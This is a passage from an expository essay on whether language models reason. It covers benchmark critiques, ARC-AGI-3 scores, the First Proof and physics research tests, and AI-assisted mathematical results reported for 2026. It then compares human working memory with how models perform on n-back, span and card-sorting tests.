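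A high test score sometimes reflects the ability of the people who built the model's software more than the model's own. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had built by hand for a familiar game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The result on the unfamiliar game showed that the people who wrote the software had supplied much of the strategy.

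Even with these remedies, no test of behaviour can distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and Block made the same point with his example of a look-up table. But a critic who says that a model may have a different ability that always produces the same behaviour is no longer predicting that the model will fail a test.

### The 2026 survey of reasoning failures

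In their February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Peiyang Song, Pengrui Han and Noah Goodman collected hundreds of studies of reasoning failures. They sort the failures by subject into informal reasoning (such as everyday and social judgement), formal reasoning (such as logic and mathematics) and reasoning about the physical world. They also distinguish "fundamental" failures, which appear across many tasks, from limitations in a particular field and from robustness problems, where a trivial change in the question changes the answer.

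Some of the failures are very simple. Models trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. They may solve two mathematics problems separately but fail when the problems are combined. They miscount letters, give too much weight to a number mentioned early on, and choose differently when the options are reordered. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether a model can follow what other people believe. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard versions but still made mistakes when the tests were changed slightly. Models that direct robots sometimes propose physically impossible actions.

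Live Science's account of the survey lists three complaints about existing benchmarks: rewording a prompt can change the result, tests become contaminated with use, and most score only the outcome. Song told the magazine that the survey's position is "not that benchmarks are flawed, but that they need to evolve". The survey recommends keeping old questions that models found hard, adding sections aimed at known weaknesses, and taking new questions from private collections and annual competitions. It also describes ways to change a problem without changing its logic, such as reordering the premises or renaming the variables in a program. These are practical versions of Harding and Sharadin's test for trying.

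The survey lists useful things to check, but it is easy to read too much into its label "fundamental". It attributes such failures to the architecture in one place and to "architectural or training constraints" in another, and the difference is crucial to the critics' argument. The reversal curse doesn't affect BERT, which is also a transformer but learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. The problem therefore seems to come from predicting text in one direction, and researchers have reduced it in ordinary models by adding reversed sentences to the training data.

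We also can't learn how common failure is from a collection of failures. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some kinds of failure, and most of the studies they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier.

### Chollet's objection and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has an objection that applies even to a test without these faults. He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, because a system with enough practice or built-in knowledge can become good at almost any fixed task. If one player masters a game in ten rounds and another needs ten million, both can get the same score on a test of how well they play afterwards. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently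 as a human can.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* ("Austrian AI research initiative wins international AI ARC Prize").

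ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People with no preparation solved every game. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. The baseline is the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. Full marks therefore mean matching a good human player, and a typical person would score less than 100%.

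| Model | Official setup at the time | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The results for the last two models and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the standings released on 4 December. The developer's settings let a model keep its reasoning between moves, while the standard setup by then kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward. Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and they were not designed for the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned the games into logical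 rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

Language models have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, so any argument that they could not must have a false premise. It is less clear whether they learn as efficiently as people. The score counts only actions that change the state of the game, and leaves out thinking between moves and everything the model learned in training. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, but that also leaves out the cost of training.

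Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although the test can't identify the data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice with a genre helps people too.

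Chollet's objection therefore remains unresolved, but it concerns intelligence rather than reasoning, since a system could reason well about a problem after an enormous amount of training. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and it will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

### Could any failure count against the models?

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Nobody can try every set of conditions, so failed tests can't prove that a model lacks a capability. Critics can therefore fairly complain that no result could prove the models' defenders wrong if they count every success and blame every failure on the prompt.

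The logical reply at the start of this section avoids this problem because it uses only successes. The problem arises when a defender explains away a failure, so the explanation should be specific enough to test. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8% to software that discarded the model's reasoning, and the score rose when OpenAI kept the reasoning. If the score hadn't changed, the explanation would have been wrong. The suggestion that another prompt might work offers no similar test, and it deserves little weight after a serious search for such a prompt.

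A prompt can also give too much help. An instruction to output 57 gets the correct sum from the model when the answer to an addition problem is 57, but the person who wrote the instruction did the addition. The harder people have to work to find a successful prompt, and the more of the solution it contains, the less the success can be credited to the model.

A failure is evidence of a real limit when it persists despite better prompts, more time, careful marking and training on the task itself, and when models from different developers share it. Even then, the failure may be temporary. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 ARC-AGI-3 games in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kinds of mistake and scored below 1%. Later models scored above 60% within the year.

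Better evidence comes from a theory that predicts where a model will fail and what will change that limit. Merrill and Sabharwal tested such a theory by training transformers to track five objects in a single pass. Because the models were trained on the task, lack of practice does not obviously explain their failures, and the limit changed with depth about as the theory predicted. If depth is the obstacle, writing out the intermediate steps should remove it, and in He and colleagues' experiments it did.

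## Results on problems with no published answer

A model can't recall an answer that appeared nowhere in its training text. Success on problems with no published answer is therefore the hardest evidence for critics to dismiss, although these problems may closely resemble ones in that text.

### From school contests to research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, sets six new problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised theorem-proving systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 of the 42 points. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that a year later Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working entirely in ordinary language, and that the contest's coordinators graded its answers. An OpenAI reasoning model also scored 35, graded by three former medallists. Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth, which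 almost every human contestant also failed, according to Vatter in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved all six problems in a single attempt without human steering.

The 2025 results count against the claim that errors must ruin any long argument a model writes one token at a time. They are weaker evidence on whether models only recombine what they have read. Models have read the same decades of past problems that contestants study, so a new problem may need only a familiar trick.

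In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test models on questions from their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that they had already answered in about five pages or less. They put the encrypted answers online and released the key about a week later. Many of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that a larger proof depends on. The test covers only the last stage of research, not choosing what to study or inventing the concepts to study it with.

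In the organisers' own trials, public models from OpenAI and Google produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. An unreleased OpenAI model did better, with about five solutions that experts judged correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language.

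But the first round was poorly controlled. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. First Proof therefore ran the later rounds itself, gave each system 24 hours without human help, and recruited about thirty expert referees to mark the anonymised answers.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
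| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Two or three referees per answer | Two or three referees per answer, with negative scores for wrong proofs |
| Public models, one prompt per problem | 2 of 10 | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Best system | 6 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In June, an answer passed if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scores for that round vary between accounts because some answers were close to that line. ProofCouncil, a system that calls several companies' models many times, did best in both later rounds. It was developed by a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run in October, compared with $36 for giving each problem to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once.

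The other October entrants solved fewer problems. MerLean, an academic system, solved four. Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five, and a system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, because the problems and the scoring changed. The rise from four or five to seven is therefore only a rough measure of progress.

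The June scores probably understate how well the systems could do on an average lemma. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors first tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute time limit. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

Even a result from a single prompt may come from more than one network. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's entrant in June, as several models combined in one framework. In October, GPT-6 Astra could also search the web, which had useful methods but not the answers.

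### What the referees found

The referees' reports from June are more informative than the scores about whether the systems only recombined known work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a variation on a problem about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He had solved the original after working on it on and off for about four years, and he expected a good graduate student who knew his solution to solve the variation fairly quickly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, including the labels, without citing it. But the second half of its answer contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

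Another problem concerned coins whose weights add up to 1. Each coin lands heads with probability p, so the total weight of the heads is p on average. The task was to find the values of p for which the chance that this total is at least p is itself at least p, whatever the weights. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by noticing a link to a conjecture almost 40 years old.

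ProofCouncil missed the link, although models are expected to know the literature well. But it showed that the claim fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the claim for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees judged the mathematics correct and the result for p = 2/k apparently new.

One system correctly proved a result about random heat flow, using a different approach from the human proof. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Closely related work in the literature clearly helped the systems, but it wasn't necessary for success.

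The referees also complained about the writing. Many answers set out the routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest one as "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Most of the passing answers were mathematically sound but poor as papers. Attribution had improved by October, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra, had seven. Missing citations make it harder to tell how much of a proof is new, though they don't make the proof invalid.

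### Fifty calculations in physics

Physicists have run a similar test with numerical answers instead of proofs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem, and 46 without web search. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both with and without web search.

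At first, Astra seemed to have answered several more problems incorrectly. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. A model that reproduced its sources' mistakes would have been unlikely to match them.

Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend a known result. One problem asks for a quantity from black-hole physics in four dimensions, while the relevant paper works in five. The solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. This took one of the researchers about a day. With web search available, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. Astra got the right answer, so the problem distinguished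 a model that adapted the source from two that copied it.

Some of the specialists had used AI tools while preparing their problems, so a few answers could have leaked. Each system ran only once, and only final answers were graded. Because the agents could always write and run programs, their scores don't show what a network can calculate on its own.

The same physicists point out that AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in their field. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has found a good question. In their experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are worth working on and seldom switch to an easier, equally interesting one when they get stuck, though the physicists can't quantify this impression.

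### The research results of 2026

The problems in these tests already had known answers. AI systems have also answered questions that nobody had answered before, but an earlier claim of this kind is a reason to be cautious. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about.

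Nothing similar explains the main results of 2026:

| Result | AI system | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved (May) | An unreleased OpenAI reasoning model | Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote it up |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved (July) | Claude Fable 5 | The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the model |
| Exponential time hypothesis refuted (October) | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Anthropic reports no human input to its core algorithm |
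| VP ≠ VNP proved (November) | Systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Human share unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | An unreleased version of Claude, with the proof checker Lean | Alpöge chose the approach and directed the search |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, said he would recommend the proof to a leading journal without hesitation.

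The Jacobian conjecture is easier to explain in full because the check is so simple. It concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in a space, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y).

This rule can be undone, because a result of (u, v) must have come from (u − v², v). The rule's Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For this rule, the determinant is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the rule can be undone near that point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a determinant with the same nonzero value everywhere guarantees that a polynomial rule can be undone as a whole.

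Disproving the Jacobian conjecture required finding polynomials whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant but which send two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because the inverse would have to send one point back to two. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample that shows the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check it without trusting the model or following its reasoning, by multiplying out the determinant, confirming that every term containing a variable cancels, and then putting in the two points.

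The search was the hard part, because almost any choice of complicated polynomials leaves terms that don't cancel. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, suggests that the model combined a kind of learned intuition with extensive computer search. If reasoning is defined by the process that produces an answer, a counterexample is weaker evidence of reasoning than a long proof, because a blind search could in principle find one by chance. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that a blind search would do so in the Jacobian case.

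Proving VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, required a different kind of argument. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two formulas look almost alike for larger grids too, but mathematicians know an efficient way to calculate only the determinant. Proving the conjecture meant ruling out every efficient arithmetic method for the permanent, including methods nobody has thought of. Root.cz (2026) reports that both companies published Lean versions of their proofs, and that Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers.

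The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how far the count of prime numbers up to a given size can differ from the best estimates. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about six weeks on it with Claude. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He wrote that Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him, and that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

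The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. Lean confirms that each step follows, but people still need to know that the code proves the right statement. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library. Separate programs then checked the proof itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments.

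None of these results came from a single pass through a network, so they don't conflict with the limits on what one pass can compute. The unit distance disproof is the clearest evidence about a model with a chain of thought, since Bubeck says the model worked without Lean. The Riemann proof is evidence about a mathematician, a model and a proof checker working together. That proof refutes the claim that a language model can contribute nothing new to an argument, but a critic can still argue that the model needed a person to guide it and software to catch its mistakes.

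All five results are also successes that companies or their staff chose to announce. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI solved ten other open problems in August for less than $2,000 each, it didn't disclose how many attempts had failed. According to later figures in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released 372 groups of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. In an earlier study, Aletheia solved four of 700 open Erdős problems by itself. These figures describe how reliable the systems are on open problems, but they don't make a verified proof weaker evidence of capability.

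### Do the models favour counterexamples?

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (May 2026), Gowers described how the model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. By August, he had noticed that the most famous results from language models were nearly all examples or counterexamples, a pattern he examined in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). The models could also prove general theorems, but most of these were less important.

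He doubted that the logical form of the problems explained this. A counterexample shows that something exists, but so do many results that are not examples. Ivan Vinogradov's theorem can be stated as "there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes", and the hard part is proving the claim for every odd number beyond that point. Searching for a proof also involves finding things, such as a useful intermediate statement.

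Gowers suggested that the pattern comes from two other strengths. Models know an enormous amount of mathematics, and they work fast enough to try many unpromising ideas until one succeeds. These strengths help with finding examples by methods such as testing a stock of standard objects or choosing one at random. They help less when the method is to start with an almost unspecified object, work out what properties it needs, and narrow it down over many rounds. There are many ways to continue at each round, so this method requires a good sense of which are worth pursuing.

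He thought the models still lacked this sense. In his conversations with ChatGPT, it often reported that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He also thought training might not supply the skill, because published proofs leave out their authors' dead ends and a system that can run a huge search has little need to search efficiently.

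Some later results fit the pattern Gowers described. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis was a counterexample, an algorithm that could not exist if the hypothesis were true. But the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are general statements, and both are at least as important as the counterexamples Gowers had in mind. He had expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and by the end of November the gap between the best theorems and the best counterexamples had closed.

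His explanation has held up better than the pattern. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford said this proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together, as one would expect from a system with wide knowledge and great persistence. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge did some of the pruning when he chose which two ideas to combine, so it isn't a clean test of whether Claude could have done it.

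Other evidence supports the opposite view. On a first look, Keating thought the Riemann proof took a completely different approach from the quasi-Riemann one. Root.cz reports that several of the November results in computer science share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are multidimensional grids of numbers. A reusable framework seems less likely than a single counterexample to be a lucky find.

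Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used an unexpected method that other mathematicians quickly took up. The Riemann proof may turn out to be such a proof, but mathematicians first have to understand it.

### New ideas and simple mistakes

In February 2026, the mathematician Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and co-founder of First Proof, said he had not seen a plausible example of a language model coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". In the interview, published in The Indian Express as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), he also said that the models' proofs could read like the work of a weak undergraduate who gets lost, writes "and therefore" and prays, though their ability to string known arguments together sometimes impressed him.

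His remark was reasonable when he made it, but it is much harder to defend after the November results. It also sets a higher standard than reasoning requires, since mathematicians too build most of their proofs from known ideas.

Taken together, the evidence refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't reach new and sound conclusions. If reasoning is defined by its results, these systems reason, but the evidence doesn't show that they work the way people do. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, told The Standard that he wished a person had refuted it, because a person could have explained the thinking behind the result, which he considers often more valuable than the solution.

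Success on difficult proofs also doesn't guarantee reliability on easier tasks. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two of the physics problems as impossible. One of the June entrants in First Proof spent its whole answer to the first problem trying to prove a false statement. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* contrasts the breakthrough on Erdős's geometry problem with mistakes on a basic counting task.

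Vatter, a mathematics professor, describes the models' abilities as sharply uneven. A model may solve a problem that takes people years of study to approach, then make mistakes in basic logic. He finds this mixture quite unlike what he sees in his students.

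## Working memory and attention in people and in models

The second standard reply to the critics is that people also reason under tight limits. Psychologists have long measured those limits, mostly by testing how much a person can keep in working memory, the small store that holds information for a few seconds while it is being used. Researchers have since given many of the same tests to language models, but the tests don't always measure the same thing in models as they do in people.

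### Seven items, then four

People can usually repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller (1956) concluded that this limit applies to the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits. If the limit applied to the amount of information, people would remember only two or three such words, but they remember about five.

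Learning makes chunks bigger. The string 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, about twice as many as most people can repeat. Split into threes, with each group renamed as a number from 0 to 7, it becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6, which is easy to repeat. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced this method until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Chess experts seem to have a similar advantage, since they remember larger chunks than other players but no more of them.

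Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that even seven is too high, because people group the items or silently repeat them. When experimenters prevent both, the average falls to between three and five chunks. Three of the experiments he reviewed show how this works:

- In 1960, George Sperling flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could report about four. If a tone right after the flash told them which row to report, they could name most or all of it, so nearly the whole display was still available for an instant. A second later, they could name only about 1.3 letters from the row, or about four for all three rows.
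- Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second, followed by a second display in which one colour might have changed. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more.
- Cowan's own team had people play a rhyming game while ignoring digits in their headphones. Now and then the game stopped and the players had to report the last list. Adults got about 3.5 digits in the right position, however long the list was. When they listened to the digits, they got 5.4.

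Working memory capacity varies with the person and the material, so neither four nor seven items is a fixed limit. Estimates for individual adults in Cowan's experiment ranged from about two to almost six items. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can hold about eight digits, six concrete words or four to five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes.

Cowan attributes the limit on working memory to attention. He thinks a person can keep many recent items easily accessible but can attend to only about four chunks at once. Attention is also limited in other ways. People can follow only one stream of speech at a time, and they often miss a large change in a scene if something briefly interrupts their view.

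Other psychologists divide working memory into parts. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* outlines the best-known scheme, which Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. A phonological loop holds words and sounds, a visuo-spatial sketchpad holds images and locations, and a central executive controls what goes in and out of both. In 2000, Baddeley added an episodic buffer that binds the different kinds of information. The loop can retain its contents for as long as a person silently repeats them, but it holds only about as much as the person can say in two seconds.

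### Multiplying 47 by 68

Mental arithmetic fills this store quickly. To multiply 47 by 68, a person might start with 47 × 60 = 2,820 and then split 47 × 8 into 40 × 8 = 320 and 7 × 8 = 56. Just before multiplying 7 by 8, the person has to hold 2,820, 320, 7 and 8, which is four chunks if each number counts as one. The remaining sums, 320 + 56 = 376 and 2,820 + 376 = 3,196, are easier.

Every step is simple, but it is easy to misremember 2,820 as 2,280 after working out 376. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found a similar slip in memory for word lists. As the lists got longer, people made more errors, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but lost track of where each one went.

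Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. Multiplying 4,738 by 6,825, for example, takes four partial products, from 28,428,000 down to 23,690. Even someone who adds each one to a running total has to remember 32,313,160 while working out 4,738 × 5. With a pencil and paper, anyone who knows the method can do the same arithmetic, because they can write down the intermediate results instead of remembering them.

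### The parts side by side

A language model has no single component that corresponds to working memory. Several parts do some of the same work:

| In a person | Nearest counterpart in a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Weights | The weights stay fixed after training |
| A page of notes in view | Context window | Every token is available in every pass |
| Focus of attention, about four chunks | Attention over earlier text | No fixed number of items |
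| Thoughts held in mind | Internal activations, the vectors computed during a pass | They depend entirely on the text and the weights |
| Working on paper | Chain of thought | The software may delete it between turns |

The main difference between human working memory and a model's attention is that a person who hears a list has to remember it, while a model can attend to any earlier token in its context window. The model is more like a person who has the list on the desk. Cowan excluded experiments that left the display visible during recall, because people could look at it again to refresh their memory. By that standard, hardly any memory tests of language models measure working memory capacity.

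One advantage people have over models is that they can think of a number, say nothing and still remember it a minute later. A model's activations at earlier positions remain available to later passes, but the network could recompute them from the same text. Chance enters only when the software picks a token, so if a model settles on a number without writing it down, the same text will always lead it to the same number.

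### What n-back measures

The n-back task is a standard test of human working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In the sequence Z, X, Z, Q, X, the second Z is a match if n is 2. The participant must remember the last n letters in order, adding each new one and dropping the oldest. People usually do much worse when n reaches 3.

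Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For each n from 1 to 3, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each sequence. They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well a player distinguishes matches from other letters. A player who catches half the matches and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. The team had chosen a d′ of 1 as the threshold for the limit of capacity, and GPT-3.5 fell to around that level at n = 3. They called this limit "strikingly similar" to the human one.

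But similar scores don't imply a similar cause. When GPT-3.5 answered, the letter from three steps back was still in its context window. The model only had to find it there, as Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024) departed even further from the human test in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models* by giving models the whole sequence at once.

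Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that many of the failures are better explained by models doing the wrong task. They had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, which showed which task it was doing. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, nearly always named the previous letter instead of the one two back, even after instructions and a full worked example of the 2-back task. A person who did this would have misunderstood the rules. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but had drifted towards the 1-back task by about halfway through, and it drifted further when Hu and Lewis put more 1-back answers into its record.

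Llama 3.1 70B followed the instructions and named the right letter 99% of the time in the 2-back task and 93% in the 3-back task. In the 10-back task, it was right 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples of every easier version. These figures are more informative than the usual score for matches, because two thirds of the letters are not matches and always answering "different" would score 67%.

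When Hu and Lewis had models recite the last few letters before each answer in the n-back test, accuracy improved a lot, even in the weakest models. People don't have time to do this in the standard test. So the human-like limit in GPT-3.5 was probably a problem with following the task, and a better model or a different answer format could remove it. Cowan doesn't consider n-back a pure test of capacity even in people, because constantly updating the list may itself take up memory.

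### Long spans and weak control

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models from 2024 a wider set of tests. In the digit-span tests, the model repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards. In operation span, it has to check sums such as (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 in between the digits it must remember. Reading span works the same way, with sentences to judge and words to remember. The human figures are rough estimates from earlier studies.

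| Test | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forwards | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

Language models can repeat longer lists of digits in order than people can because the task is copying. Reversing a list is much harder for the models, although people can typically manage only about five digits backwards. Reversal is probably harder for models because training text contains many passages repeated in order and very few repeated in reverse. The digits are equally available in both tests, so the difference must come from what the model has to do with them.

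The models did worst on tests of mental control. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and uses feedback of "right" or "wrong" to work out the current rule. The rule changes without warning. People usually find the new rule in about two tries and get 70–80% of the cards right. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports 27–44% for the same six models. Picking one of the three rules at random would give about 33%. In the 2026 study, the team included the winning strategy in some prompts (keep a rule that works and switch after an error), but the models still scored well below people.

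In another test, the flanker task, the player must respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore the rest. When the outer letters called for a different response, the models were right only 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. The team suggests that the models may have trouble ignoring distractions, but they may also have trouble finding the middle, because tokenizers can merge several letters into one token. When all the letters call for the same response, a model can answer correctly without finding the middle.

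Two small reasoning models did better on a flanker test but not on card sorting. None of the eight models is close to the best models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But they do show a difference from people, in whom memory span and control of attention tend to go together. Psychologists use working memory to predict how well someone will reason about new problems. These models had very long spans but poor control, so a long span in a model isn't evidence of the other abilities that usually accompany it in people.

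### Is there a number in there?

Huang and colleagues tested models on information that was never in the text, so that the models could not find it by looking back. Their prompt asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and included a ready-made reply in which the model said it had done so. They then asked whether the number was 1 in 200 separate trials, and ran another 200 trials for each number from 2 to 10.

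If a player has one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. For most of the 17 models tested, the total was far lower. Several versions of GPT-4o never said yes. Models that did say yes did so most often for 7, which is also a popular choice among people.

A total of 1 would not prove that a model had a number in mind, because a player with no number who said yes to each question 10% of the time would also have a total of 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.005 when it was 1 to 40. A player with a single number in mind could not produce those last two totals.

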